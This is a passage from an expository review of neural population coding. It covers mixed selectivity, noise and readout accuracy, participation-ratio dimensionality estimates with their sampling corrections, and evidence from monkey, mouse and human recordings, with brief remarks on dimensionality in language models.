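These counts treat each condition as a single point, but trial-to-trial noise spreads it into a cloud. Suppose a population has three directions that carry a, b and s × ab, where s is the strength of the interaction. Without noise, every dichotomy of the four conditions is separable for any s above zero. But a readout for the match rule can use only the third direction, where the signal is +s or −s. If the noise along each direction has a standard deviation of 0.25, the readout is right on 66% of trials when s is 0.1 and on 98% when s is 0.5.

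Noise can also make a code look more separable than it is. Fusi and colleagues describe four conditions whose average responses lie on a plane. Noise on individual trials pushes the points off the plane, and a readout may then separate them by luck. As with tuning fits, the error shows up only when the readout is tested on held-out trials.

High-order mixing may be especially sensitive to noise. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a simulated network whose inputs received increasing noise. Units' selectivity disappeared faster the more variables it combined, and the network's performance fell along with it.

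Noise in the input creates a difficulty because the nonlinearity that separates different stimuli also separates noisy versions of the same stimulus. *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) analyses this conflict between discrimination, which means responding differently to similar inputs, and generalisation, which here means responding consistently to noisy variations of the same input. As the title indicates, the balance depends on sparseness, which is how few of the units respond to any one input.

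The fruit fly's sense of smell shows why neither extreme works well. Its mushroom body, a centre for learning about odours, has about 2,000 cells called Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* considers what would happen if each odour activated just one of them. The fly could easily tell odours apart, but it would miss an odour whenever that one cell failed to respond. It also couldn't generalise between similar mixtures, because their responses would not overlap. A sparse code in which each odour activates several cells keeps some overlap.

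### Reliability without a linear readout

Part of the case for mixing does not depend on linear readouts. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman assume an ideal decoder, which picks the stimulus most likely to have produced the response, and ask how often noise makes it choose the wrong one. In their model, each unit responds to one combination of O feature values, and the population contains a unit for every such combination. The code has pure selectivity when O = 1 and is fully mixed when O equals K, the number of features.

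For three binary features, the pure code has six units, three of which respond to any given stimulus. The code for pairs has 12 units, again with three active, and the fully mixed code has eight units with one active. The decoder is most likely to confuse the stimuli with the most similar response patterns, so the important quantity is the squared distance between those patterns divided by the response energy (the sum of the squared activities). Johnston, Palmer and Freedman show that this ratio is 2O/K. Changing one feature changes a fraction O/K of the active units, which is a third in the pure code, two-thirds in the code for pairs and all of them in the fully mixed code.

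Mixing greatly reduces errors. Suppose the three codes use the same response energy, and the noise in each unit has a standard deviation one-sixth the length of the response vector. The model's approximate formula then gives error rates of about 2% for the pure code, 0.08% for pairs and 0.008% for the fully mixed code. This benefit remains even if the downstream circuit does not use match rules or parity.

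Mixed codes need more units. With six features of ten values each, a pure code needs 60 units, a code for pairs 1,500 and a fully mixed code a million. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman include the energy needed to keep idle neurons alive and still find that mixed codes do better over a wide range of energy budgets. Earlier models favoured less mixing, partly because they gave a fixed number of units random selectivity, so many combinations had no unit of their own. The best amount of mixing therefore depends on how many neurons are available and how well they cover the combinations.

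The best code also depends on which errors matter. In a fully mixed code, all response patterns are equally far apart, so when the decoder makes an error, it is as likely to pick a stimulus that differs in every feature as one that differs slightly in a single feature. Pure and partly mixed codes produce more errors, but the errors tend to be smaller. These codes can do better than the fully mixed code when energy is scarce and the size of an error matters, as in judging an angle.

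### Generalising to new conditions

Equal spacing also removes information about which conditions are alike, which a readout needs to handle a condition it wasn't trained on. Researchers test for this information with cross-condition generalisation, which evaluates a readout on conditions left out of training, whereas ordinary cross-validation uses new trials from the training conditions. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a readout that learns to tell triangles from circles using only red shapes and then has to classify blue ones. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable abstract if a readout for it passes this test.

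On the cube, a readout for A trained only when B and C are absent works in all the other conditions, because A always shifts the population's activity in the same direction. At the other extreme, eight units each respond to a different condition. All 35 dichotomies are then separable, but a new condition activates a unit that was silent throughout training. The readout has no learned weight for that unit, so it performs at chance.

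Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, place random patterns at this flexible extreme. They place representations that keep only the information needed for the current response at the opposite extreme, where they generalise well but allow few other rules. Fusi and colleagues describe a case in which discarding a direction helps. An animal judging which of two sounds is louder needs only the difference in intensity. A readout trained on a few examples may rely on accidental variation in overall loudness, and projecting the activity onto the difference prevents this.

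Codes between the extremes can have much of both advantages, as the population with directions a, b and s × ab shows. Suppose we train a readout for A on trials with B present, using the line between the two average responses as its axis, and test it on trials with B absent. The signal along that axis in the test trials is (1 − s²)/√(1 + s²). The table gives the accuracy for noise with a standard deviation of 0.25.

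| Interaction strength s | Share of variance due to the interaction | Match rule | A, tested with B absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 29% | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 33% | over 99.9% | 50% |

At a strength of 0.5, both readouts are almost always right, although separate tuning curves for A and B would miss only 11% of the variance. Bernardi and colleagues describe the same geometry as a distorted square. In their simulations, separability and cross-condition generalisation both stayed high across a wide range of distortions.

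Johnston, Fine and colleagues derive the compromise for an animal that chooses between an offer on the left and one on the right, and so must bind each value to its position. If value and position had purely additive effects, a good offer on the left and a poor one on the right would produce the same summed response as the reverse arrangement. They therefore divide the code into a rectangle, which holds the additive effects, and a nonlinear displacement of each corner. In their theory, binding errors depend only on the size of the displacement relative to the noise. Generalisation errors fall as the side of the rectangle that represents value gets longer, and rise as the displacements grow. A modest displacement can prevent most binding errors while leaving the values on the two sides in a largely common format.

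If the interaction in the example grows beyond 1, the readout for A does worse than chance when B is absent, because A then shifts the activity in the opposite direction along the readout's axis. A score well below 50% therefore shows a consistent relationship between conditions. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports such a case from people chasing prey on a screen. A readout trained to tell whether the player was on the left or right scored 73% when applied to the position of the pursued prey and 32% when applied to that of the ignored prey. The activity still carried the ignored prey's position, but a downstream neuron would have to reverse the readout's answer to use it.

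## Estimating dimensionality with the participation ratio

In recorded data, every direction in activity space has some variance, if only from noise, so a plain count of occupied directions would be limited only by the number of units or conditions. Researchers therefore use soft counts that give weak directions little weight. A popular one is the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

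where the λs are the covariance eigenvalues, that is, the variances along the principal directions. If D of them equal c and the rest are zero, the ratio is (Dc)² / (Dc²) = D.

Adding a very small eigenvalue raises the rank (the number of non-zero eigenvalues) by one but barely changes the participation ratio. Ten eigenvalues of 1 and one of 0.01 have a rank of 11 and a participation ratio of 10.02. In the 2×2 example, the population with the B-only unit has a rank of 2 and a participation ratio of 1.6, while the population with the match unit has a rank of 3 and a participation ratio of 2.0.

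### The eight-condition cube

Three binary variables have three main effects and four interactions (A×B, A×C, B×C and A×B×C). Suppose the seven effects lie along seven perpendicular directions in activity space, so that the variance of each effect is an eigenvalue. In the table, the variance of each main effect is fixed at 1 and only the variance of the interactions changes.

| Variance of each interaction | Participation ratio | Rank | Variance held by main effects |
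|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 7 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 7 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 7 | 60% |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 43% |

In the third row, the ratio is 3.4² / 3.04 = 3.8. Rounding this to four directions would underestimate the code's dimensionality, because the code has rank 7 and a linear readout can separate every dichotomy without noise. The weak directions can still be useful with some noise. If the noise along each direction has a standard deviation of 0.25, a readout for parity, which depends entirely on the three-way interaction, is right on about 90% of trials.

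Different eigenvalue spectra can also have the same participation ratio. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, give the example of eigenvalues 7, 7 and 1, which have the same ratio as 9, 3 and 3, about 2.27. The ratio also doesn't depend on which variables the directions encode. A population that encodes only the three pairwise interactions, at equal strength, has a ratio of 3, and so does one that encodes only the three main effects. But the first population's activity is the same when all three variables are reversed, so no readout of any kind could recover A from it.

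### Too few stimuli and units

An experimenter presents a sample of possible stimuli and records a sample of the units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that both kinds of sampling make the participation ratio too low. On average,

1/estimate ≈ 1/stimuli + 1/units + 1/true value.

The first term comes from comparing stimuli with themselves. If every stimulus evokes a response pattern of length 1, the reciprocal of the participation ratio is the average squared inner product between the patterns for two stimuli. This average is low for different stimuli if the code has many dimensions, but a pattern's inner product with itself is always 1. With P stimuli, one pair in every P is a self-pair, which adds about 1/P to the average. The same argument applied to pairs of units gives the second term.

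With 200 stimuli, 100 units and a true value of 50, the reciprocals sum to 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.035, so the estimate is 1/0.035, or about 29. With 100 stimuli and 100 units, true values of 50 and 500 give estimates of 25 and about 45, so a tenfold difference between two codes shrinks to less than twofold. With these sample sizes, the estimate cannot exceed 50 for any code.

Solving the formula for the true value works poorly near that ceiling, because a small measurement error causes a large change in the result. With 100 stimuli and 100 units, an estimate of 45 implies a true value of 450, and an estimate of 47 implies almost 800.

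The formula assumes that there are many stimuli and units, both randomly sampled, and that the true value is large. It also assumes that total activity is similar across stimuli and across units, and its derivation leaves out centring. When activity is uneven, Chun and colleagues replace the number of stimuli or units with a smaller effective number. For example, with 200 stimuli and a true value of 50, the estimate falls from 29 to about 15 if a few strongly responding units make 100 units count as 25. Sparse responses can therefore make a code look lower-dimensional than it is.

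### Correcting for the sample

Chun and colleagues remove most of this bias by averaging only over distinct stimuli and distinct units. The denominator of the participation ratio averages products of four responses, those of two units to two stimuli, and the ordinary calculation includes products in which the two stimuli or the two units are the same. The corrected estimator leaves these out and treats the numerator in the same way. Centring the data adds products that involve three or four stimuli, so the method needs at least four stimuli and two units.

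The corrected numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Researchers can also correct for the sampling of units alone or of conditions alone. In a complete eight-condition design, for example, only the units are a sample, because the eight conditions are the whole set of interest.

Chun and colleagues first tested the estimator on simulated data with a true dimensionality of 50. They varied the number of stimuli while keeping 100 units, and varied the number of units while keeping 200 stimuli. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of both, with a slight bias in very small samples. By their formula, the signal variance was 50 and the noise variance only 0.2, so this mainly tested the correction for sampling, not for noise.

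They then used four sets of responses to natural images: calcium imaging from mouse primary visual cortex, local field potentials from macaque V4, spikes from macaque inferotemporal cortex, and brain scans of human inferotemporal cortex. Nobody knows the true dimensionality of these data, so they tested whether each estimate stayed the same when they discarded stimuli or units. The corrected estimate changed least in all four datasets. Stability is weaker evidence than agreement with a known value, since an unrepresentative choice of neurons could give a stable but wrong estimate.

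For the language model Llama 3, they recorded activity at the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting for the number of sentences removed the bias, while correcting for the number of units made almost no difference because they had access to all 4,096 units in a layer. With only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low in every layer, but it still showed dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and then falling. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers.

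Another approach is to predict what a larger recording would give. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, write the participation ratio of N neurons as

PR = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)).

Here v is the standard deviation of the neurons' variances, m is the mean covariance between pairs of neurons, and s is the standard deviation of those covariances, all divided by the mean variance. If the recorded neurons are representative, v, m and s stay the same in a larger sample. For example, with v = 1, m = 0 and s = 0.05, the ratio is about 102 for 275 neurons and about 370 for 10,000, and it can never exceed 400. Weak correlations thus limit the dimensionality of a large population even when they are hard to notice in any one pair.

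Dahmen and colleagues applied this formula to spontaneous activity in mouse visual cortex, recorded from an average of 319 neurons per session. They checked the method on calcium imaging of frontal cortex, with populations reaching 10,000 or more neurons. Predictions from random samples of 275 neurons were on average within one standard deviation of the measured value, with the standard deviation typically about 28% of that value. Short recordings need a correction because their noisy covariance estimates inflate s and make the dimensionality appear to level off too early.

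Wang and colleagues found that the participation ratio in whole-brain recordings from larval zebrafish rose with the number of sampled neurons and levelled off as it approached the limit predicted from the variances and covariances.

### Noise

Noise that is independent between units raises the participation ratio, the opposite of sampling's effect, because each unit's noise adds its own direction. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (Mazzucato et al., 2015) shows that N uncorrelated units with equal variance have a participation ratio of N. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the ratio cannot exceed 1/ρ², however many units there are.

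Suppose the signal in 100 units has a variance of 10 along each of three directions, and each unit also has independent noise with a variance of 0.3. The total noise variance is then 30, the same as the total signal variance. Even with unlimited trials, the participation ratio of single-trial responses is 11 instead of 3. Averaging eight repeats of each stimulus lowers it to 3.8.

Using distinct stimuli and units doesn't solve this problem, because the numerator contains squared responses, and squared noise is positive and doesn't average out. The split-half remedy is to present each stimulus twice and replace the square with the product of the two responses. The signal remains because it is the same both times, while independent noise averages to zero. In the example, the total variance falls from 60 to 30 and the ratio returns to 3.

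Chun and colleagues build this into their estimator by taking two of the four responses in each product from each repeat. The correction doesn't remove noise that persists across repeats, such as slow drift in a recording. It can also leave in noise that units share during a single presentation, for instance because the animal starts to run. In the denominator of their formula, both responses to a given stimulus come from the same repeat, so the shared noise doesn't average out. Taking them from different repeats would remove it.

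Shared noise can also lower the participation ratio. If the three signal directions are joined by one population-wide fluctuation with a variance of 60, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.1. Whether noise biases the ratio up or down therefore depends on how the noise is correlated between units.

### Centring, scaling and the choice of stimuli

Before calculating the ratio, researchers usually subtract each unit's mean response across stimuli. Without this step, the average activity counts as a separate direction, often a large one because firing rates cannot be negative. On the cube with main effects only, average activity with a squared length of 9 would reduce the ratio from 3 to 1.7. Chun and colleagues recommend centring each unit when studying how a population codes stimuli. To study how neurons vary together, they suggest instead subtracting the mean across neurons for each stimulus, which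 generally gives a different result.

Scaling affects the participation ratio because active units have more variance. Three pure units with equal variance have a ratio of 3. If one of them fires three times as strongly, its variance is nine times as large and the ratio drops to about 1.5, even though the same readouts remain possible. Dividing each unit's responses by their standard deviation restores the ratio to 3. However, it also gives units that barely respond, whose variance is mostly noise, as much weight as the others.

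Scaling can also change the effect of sample size. In zebrafish and mouse recordings, Wang and colleagues found that the eigenvalue spectrum depended more on the number of sampled neurons after they equalised the neurons' variances.

The stimulus set determines which differences can appear. For example, if A and C always occur together in the stimuli, three pure units with equal variance have a ratio of 1.8 instead of 3, because the A and C units always respond alike. One version of Chun and colleagues' estimator gives more weight to under-represented stimuli or neurons. It can correct an uneven sample, but it cannot recover combinations the experimenter never showed.

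### Variance thresholds

Many researchers instead count the principal directions needed to reach a set share of the variance. For the cube with interaction variances of 0.1, this count is three for 80%, four for 90%, six for 95% and all seven for 99%. The participation ratio needs no threshold, but its fixed weighting favours strong directions.

The participation ratio often roughly agrees with the number of directions needed to capture a fixed share of the variance. In Mazzucato and colleagues' data, it was close to the number that held 80–90% of the variance. Dahmen and colleagues found that it correlated well with the number needed for 70%. They prefer the participation ratio because they have a formula for how it changes with the number of neurons, and no such formula exists for the threshold-based counts.

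Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues of the data with those obtained after shuffling each unit's responses independently, which destroys the correlations between units. It counts the original eigenvalues that are larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones. This tests whether each direction explains more variance than expected by chance, whereas a variance threshold can include directions that carry no signal.

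### Curved surfaces

All these measures estimate embedding dimensionality, the number of directions that the responses occupy. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) distinguish this from intrinsic dimensionality, the number of variables needed to locate a point on the surface formed by the responses. A ring has an intrinsic dimensionality of 1, because one angle locates any point on it. Its embedding dimensionality is 2 if it is flat and can be much higher if it is twisted.

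Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimensionality reflects which variables a population encodes, and that embedding dimensionality reflects how the brain processes them. They describe recordings in which the activity of head-direction cells in mice formed a ring that followed the direction the animal was facing. The ring was twisted, so its embedding dimensionality was much larger than 1.

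Narrow tuning is enough to cause this gap. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, derive the covariance eigenvalues for a large population with evenly spaced, bell-shaped tuning curves. For head direction, these eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 2.0 when each curve has a standard deviation of 72°. The ratio rises to 7.2 at 18° and 39 at 3.6°, even though the population encodes a single angle in all three cases.

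The gap grows exponentially with the number of variables each unit is tuned to. Suppose each unit's response is a product of bell-shaped curves, one per variable, so that it responds only when every variable is near its preferred value. This is a form of nonlinear mixing, and the eigenvalues multiply too. If each curve's standard deviation is a tenth of the variable's range, the participation ratio without centring is about 4 for one variable, 16 for two and 64 for three. For broad tuning to eight variables, De and Chaudhuri calculate that more than 600,000 directions are needed to capture 95% of the variance.

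Estimators of intrinsic dimensionality use small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat. One common method, TwoNN, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional space, the two distances tend to be similar. The method is sensitive to noise, which scatters nearby points in every direction and so makes the two distances more similar.

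Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, show how much estimates can differ between methods. They trained a network with 256 recurrent units to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appeared. Its activity formed a cone-like surface on which two variables, the response angle and the time within the trial, locate every point. Their local estimator gave a dimensionality of 2.35, but parallel analysis gave 7 because the surface was bent, and TwoNN gave 7.03 because of noise. When they thinned the data so that the distance between neighbouring points exceeded the scale of the noise, TwoNN gave 2.05.

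Chun and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimensionality by applying their participation ratio only to points within a small radius. In simulations with noise, this method recovered the correct dimensionality, while TwoNN greatly overestimated it. In macaque primary visual cortex, its estimate was also far lower than TwoNN's.

Neighbourhood methods, by contrast, tend to underestimate high intrinsic dimensionalities when points are scarce, because the number of points that many of them need grows exponentially with the dimensionality. Jazayeri and Ostojic cite Altan and colleagues' *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* (2021) as evidence that most methods overestimate dimensionality on noisy data. Fadanni and colleagues use simulated recordings from that paper to show that common methods underestimate intrinsic dimensionalities above about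 10. Both errors can occur, depending on the noise and the number of points.

### Reading the numbers for artificial networks

Comparing an artificial network's intrinsic dimensionality with its number of units can be misleading. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensionalities of about 5 to 38 in models whose layers have 768 to 4,096 units. Jazayeri and Ostojic call the number of units the ambient dimensionality, which is only an upper limit on the number of directions in use. With such low intrinsic dimensionalities, the embedding dimensionality, which limits a linear readout, could still be a few dozen or several hundred.

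The participation ratio can still reveal large differences between similar networks. In *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), eight copies of a small language model had the same number of units and differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. The participation ratio of the early layers was between 98 and 107 in the five copies that trained successfully, and between 30 and 46 in the three that failed.

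The failed copies were also easier to interpret by one measure, since a unit's weights better predicted which inputs would drive it. Oskin reports the two measures together because a network that has lost much of its variety can seem easier to interpret than a working one.

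## Testing on recorded neurons whether mixing gives flexible readout

When a monkey learns a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled neurons in its prefrontal cortex take part. Fusi and colleagues argue that if each neuron took part in only one task, the monkey could learn just two or three such tasks before running out of neurons, and that many neurons must therefore take part in several. Linear mixing would be enough for this reuse. The stronger claim, that nonlinear mixing lets downstream neurons implement many more rules, needs evidence from whole populations. Recordings from monkeys and mice mostly support it, although in some tasks prefrontal activity has fewer dimensions than sensory activity.

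### Remembering two objects in order

Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. In recognition blocks, it then watched a second sequence and released a bar if the two matched. In recall blocks, it saw three objects and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. The four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

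Many of the neurons mixed these variables nonlinearly. One responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mostly to A or D as the second object, but only in recall blocks and only after C.

To find out how much a tuning curve misses, Rigotti and colleagues removed each neuron's ordinary selectivity for one variable at a time. They added noise that made the neuron's average response the same for every value of the variable but kept the differences between individual conditions. This made each neuron resemble the match unit, whose tuning curves are flat. A decoder could still identify the task and both objects above chance, compared with a peak accuracy close to 100% on the original responses.

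After the removal, accuracy in decoding the task started at chance and rose as the trial went on. The number of conditions explains part of this pattern. If every neuron has the same average response in both tasks, then so does any weighted sum of the neurons, and a linear readout must get at least one condition wrong. Before the first object appears, there are only two conditions, so the readout can do no better than chance. The limit rises to seven out of eight conditions after the first object and 23 out of 24 after the second. A readout could benefit from the higher limit only if the neurons differed enough in how their responses to the objects depended on the task.

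Rigotti and colleagues then estimated how many yes-or-no labellings of the conditions a linear readout could produce, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. The 24 conditions have 2^24 possible labellings, or about 16.8 million. The estimated dimensionality of the recorded responses rose with the number of neurons and reached the maximum of 24. For a simulated population of pure units with matching noise, it stayed below eight, or fewer than 256 labellings.

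This logarithm differs from the number of directions the points span. The noiseless cube spans three directions but permits 104 labellings, whose logarithm is 6.7, and 24 points can span at most 23 directions. The comparison between 24 and eight therefore describes the range of possible readouts, which is what the argument for mixing is about.

To study populations larger than the 237 recorded neurons, Rigotti and colleagues made extra neurons by relabelling the objects. For example, they took a neuron's responses to A, B, C and D and assigned them to trials with B, D, A and C. Four objects can be arranged in 24 ways, so the method could turn 237 neurons into as many as 5,688.

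Relabelling cannot create nonlinear mixing, because a pure unit stays pure whatever the objects are called. But it can add interactions that no recorded neuron shows. If the only interaction in the recordings were between object C and the task, relabelling would add neurons that combine A, B or D with the task. The method therefore assumes that which objects a neuron responds to most strongly is a matter of chance, and that the brain contains similar neurons that respond most to other objects. That is reasonable for four arbitrary objects, but would be doubtful if one of them were especially familiar or rewarding. Rigotti and colleagues checked that the extra neurons did not introduce artificial dimensions.

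They also combined neurons from different recordings as if the neurons had been active together. This leaves out noise that neurons share on a given trial, which can make a readout better or worse. In their checks, this noise made little difference to decoding.

Rigotti and colleagues found that dimensionality fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task. They used the 121 neurons with enough error trials and ruled out differences in firing rate, variability and the number of trials as explanations. A decoder could still identify the objects on error trials, so the mistakes coincided more with a loss of information about combinations than with a loss of the individual memories.

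### Separability together with generalisation

A random arrangement of points would also score highly on Rigotti and colleagues' count, but readouts trained on it would fail in new conditions. Bernardi and colleagues therefore measured both separability and cross-condition generalisation. They recorded 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus, dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and anterior cingulate cortex of two monkeys.

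The monkeys saw one of four pictures on each trial. Each picture called for either holding or releasing a button, and a correct response to two of the pictures earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four pictures changed without warning, so the monkeys had to track which of two contexts they were in. After a change, they usually got the first picture wrong but responded to the others with above-chance accuracy the first time each appeared, which suggests that they inferred the new context instead of relearning each picture.

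Just before the next picture appeared, readouts for the context and the previous trial's reward generalized to held-out conditions in all three areas. The readout for the previous action generalized in the two frontal areas but not in the hippocampus, even though an ordinary readout could decode the action there.

Ordinary readouts could also decode nearly all of the 35 balanced dichotomies. This alone is weak evidence of nonlinear mixing, because a readout of the noiseless cube trained by least squares beats chance on 31 of the 35. Its mean accuracy is 77%, higher than that of any of the three areas before the picture appeared. To get a baseline with realistic noise, Bernardi and colleagues simulated populations whose eight conditions lay at the corners of a box, and adjusted the side lengths until the simulations generalised as well as the recorded neurons. In 100 simulations for each area,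 the mean accuracy over all dichotomies never reached the recorded value.

| Area | Neurons | Mean accuracy before picture | Mean accuracy after picture | Fall in generalisation for context on errors | Fall in ordinary decoding of context on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 629 | 70% | 88% | 10.7 ± 3.8 points | 6.9 ± 10.8 points |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 414 | 75% | 89% | 6.9 ± 3.0 points | 6.3 ± 9.0 points |
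| Anterior cingulate | 335 | 74% | 88% | 6.5 ± 3.1 points | 5.3 ± 9.8 points |

After the picture appeared, mean accuracy rose and again exceeded that of the simulated boxes. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the context stopped generalising, although an ordinary readout still decoded it with about 90% accuracy. Whether an area carries a variable in a form that generalises can therefore change from one moment to the next.

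Bernardi and colleagues report that generalisation for context was significantly worse on error trials, while ordinary decoding was not. The last two columns of the table support the drop in generalisation, but they don't show that ordinary decoding was unaffected. In both frontal areas, ordinary decoding fell by almost as much as generalisation, but its estimates were about three times as uncertain. It is therefore unclear whether errors affect the geometry in particular or make context harder to decode in general.

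### Forty-three regions of the mouse cortex

Both monkey studies covered only a few areas. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, used recordings from across the mouse cortex made by the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium. All the mice performed the same task, turning a wheel to centre a striped pattern that appeared on the left or right of a screen. For long stretches the pattern appeared more often on one side, so it helped to remember where it had been. A revised version of the paper covers more than 14,000 neurons in 43 regions.

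Posani and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly each neuron's activity depended on sensory, cognitive and movement variables. If a region contained distinct types of neuron, their selectivity profiles would form clusters. Within single regions, they found clear clusters mainly in the primary sensory areas. In other regions, the profiles varied too continuously to sort into types.

Regions still differed. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the researchers could tell from a neuron's responses, with surprising accuracy, which region it came from. So a description of a region's typical tuning can be informative even when most of its neurons fit no category.

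Dimensionality rose from sensory to cognitive regions. It was lower where the profiles clustered more, because neurons with similar profiles add few new directions. Shattering dimensionality, by contrast, was close to its maximum in every region, including the sensory ones.

The preprint's title fitted only some of its results, because the code's dimensionality rises along the hierarchy and so is not equally high everywhere. *Nature* published the final version on 15 July 2026, and SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* gives the paper's title as "Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy". The new title refers to separability, which hardly varied between regions. The main findings appear unchanged. The Zuckerman Institute also describes specialised neurons in primary sensory areas and more diverse ones elsewhere, and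 still calls the population codes high-dimensional.

These results come from one fairly simple task, and a handful of conditions is easier to separate than the many an animal meets outside the laboratory. Stefano Fusi, a senior author, told the institute that the team would like to see whether neurons behave more like specialists in other tasks.

### Fewer dimensions in the prefrontal cortex

Brincat, Siegel and colleagues (2018), in *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, found dimensionality changing in the opposite direction, with the dimensionality of population activity falling progressively from sensory to intermediate to frontal areas. They compared six areas in monkeys that categorised stimuli by shape, direction of motion and colour. Activity in two visual areas, V4 and the motion-sensitive area MT, closely followed the stimuli. The lateral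 prefrontal cortex mostly represented the current rule and the category of the motion or colour.

The Picower Institute's *From seeing to judging* describes the sensory activity as covering many details of the image, and the category activity as closer to a simple judgement of "upward" or "downward". Barrett and Miller (2026) similarly describe the cortex as a whole as compressing sensory signals into more stable and relevant ones with fewer dimensions. This compression loses details, which the brain has to infer when it later remembers an event.

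Differences between the tasks probably explain why Brincat and colleagues disagree with Rigotti and colleagues. A difference between species cannot, because both groups recorded from the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys, and the neuroscientist Earl Miller is an author of both papers. In the object-sequence task, a monkey that confused any two sequences would make mistakes, so its prefrontal cortex had to keep them all distinct. A monkey judging whether dots move upward can ignore their exact direction once it knows the category. Medical Xpress' *As brain extracts meaning from vision, study tracks progression of processing* (2018) suggests combining the two results this way, so that prefrontal neurons use as many dimensions as the current goal requires.

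The number of dimensions can also change within a trial. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Their prefrontal neurons first represented the numbers precisely and in combination with their order. They then represented the decision in a low-dimensional form that did not depend on the particular numbers, and a readout of the decision worked on new pairs. Analysing only the end of the trial would therefore suggest that the area compresses information, and would miss the rich mixed code at the beginning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that dimensionality also changed as monkeys learned.

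The measure also matters, because the participation ratio gives strong directions the most weight. If the eight-condition cube has seven equal effects and a decision signal makes the variance of one of them ten times as large, the ratio falls from 7 to about 2.4, yet a linear readout can still separate every dichotomy. A strong category signal in the prefrontal cortex could lower a variance-based measure in the same way without removing any of the readouts that Rigotti and colleagues counted. Activity can be both high- and low-dimensional because researchers use several definitions of dimensionality, according to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine.

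This does less to explain the opposite trends that Brincat and colleagues and Posani and colleagues found along the cortical hierarchy, since both groups reported dimensionality itself as well as what the neurons encoded. One group studied monkeys and the other mice, but a difference between primates and rodents does not seem to explain the disagreement, because *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* reports that dimensionality rises along the hierarchy in people, as it did in the mice.

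That study used brain scans of people looking at 33 images and counted how many dimensions multidimensional scaling needed to reproduce the dissimilarities between the brain's responses. Responses in early visual areas needed relatively few, and those in frontal and parietal networks needed substantially more. Noise could produce some of this difference, because random errors in the dissimilarities take extra dimensions to reproduce, and the signal from visual areas may be cleaner. Dimensionality also rose after people had learned what the images showed. A fixed difference in noise between regions cannot explain that rise, because the comparison is between two viewings of the same images.

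The difference in results may come more from the experimental conditions than from the species. Brincat and colleagues' stimuli varied in shape, motion and colour, so sensory areas had many differences to represent, many of which frontal areas could discard. The striped pattern shown to the mice varied only in side and contrast, so sensory areas had little to represent. Posani and colleagues also included cognitive and movement variables, which areas further along the hierarchy could combine with the stimulus. On this account, dimensionality falls along the hierarchy when most of the variation in an experiment is in the stimuli, and rises when most of it is in what the animal does with them. Running both kinds of task in the same animals and applying the same measure to both would test this account.

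A similar experiment could test how much detail about a stimulus the prefrontal cortex discards. If compression is lossy, no readout of this area should distinguish stimuli within a category, however many neurons it uses. If the details are still present but weak compared with the category signal, accuracy at telling those stimuli apart should improve steadily with more neurons and trials.

### Decodable information and information the brain uses

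A decoder's success shows that a linear readout could extract the information, but not that any neuron does so. Researchers fit the decoder's weights to trials labelled with the right answer, and the decoder uses every recorded neuron. A neuron in the brain receives signals from only some of those cells and has to acquire its weights through the animal's experience. It may also have less time, because an animal often has to act before the end of the 800 milliseconds over which Rigotti and colleagues counted spikes, or the 900 that Bernardi and colleagues used.

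In one simulation, Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 showed an odd or even digit and whether the digit was greater than 4. These are two of the 35 balanced dichotomies. Readouts of the second hidden layer averaged 96% accuracy across all 35, although the task did not require the other 33.

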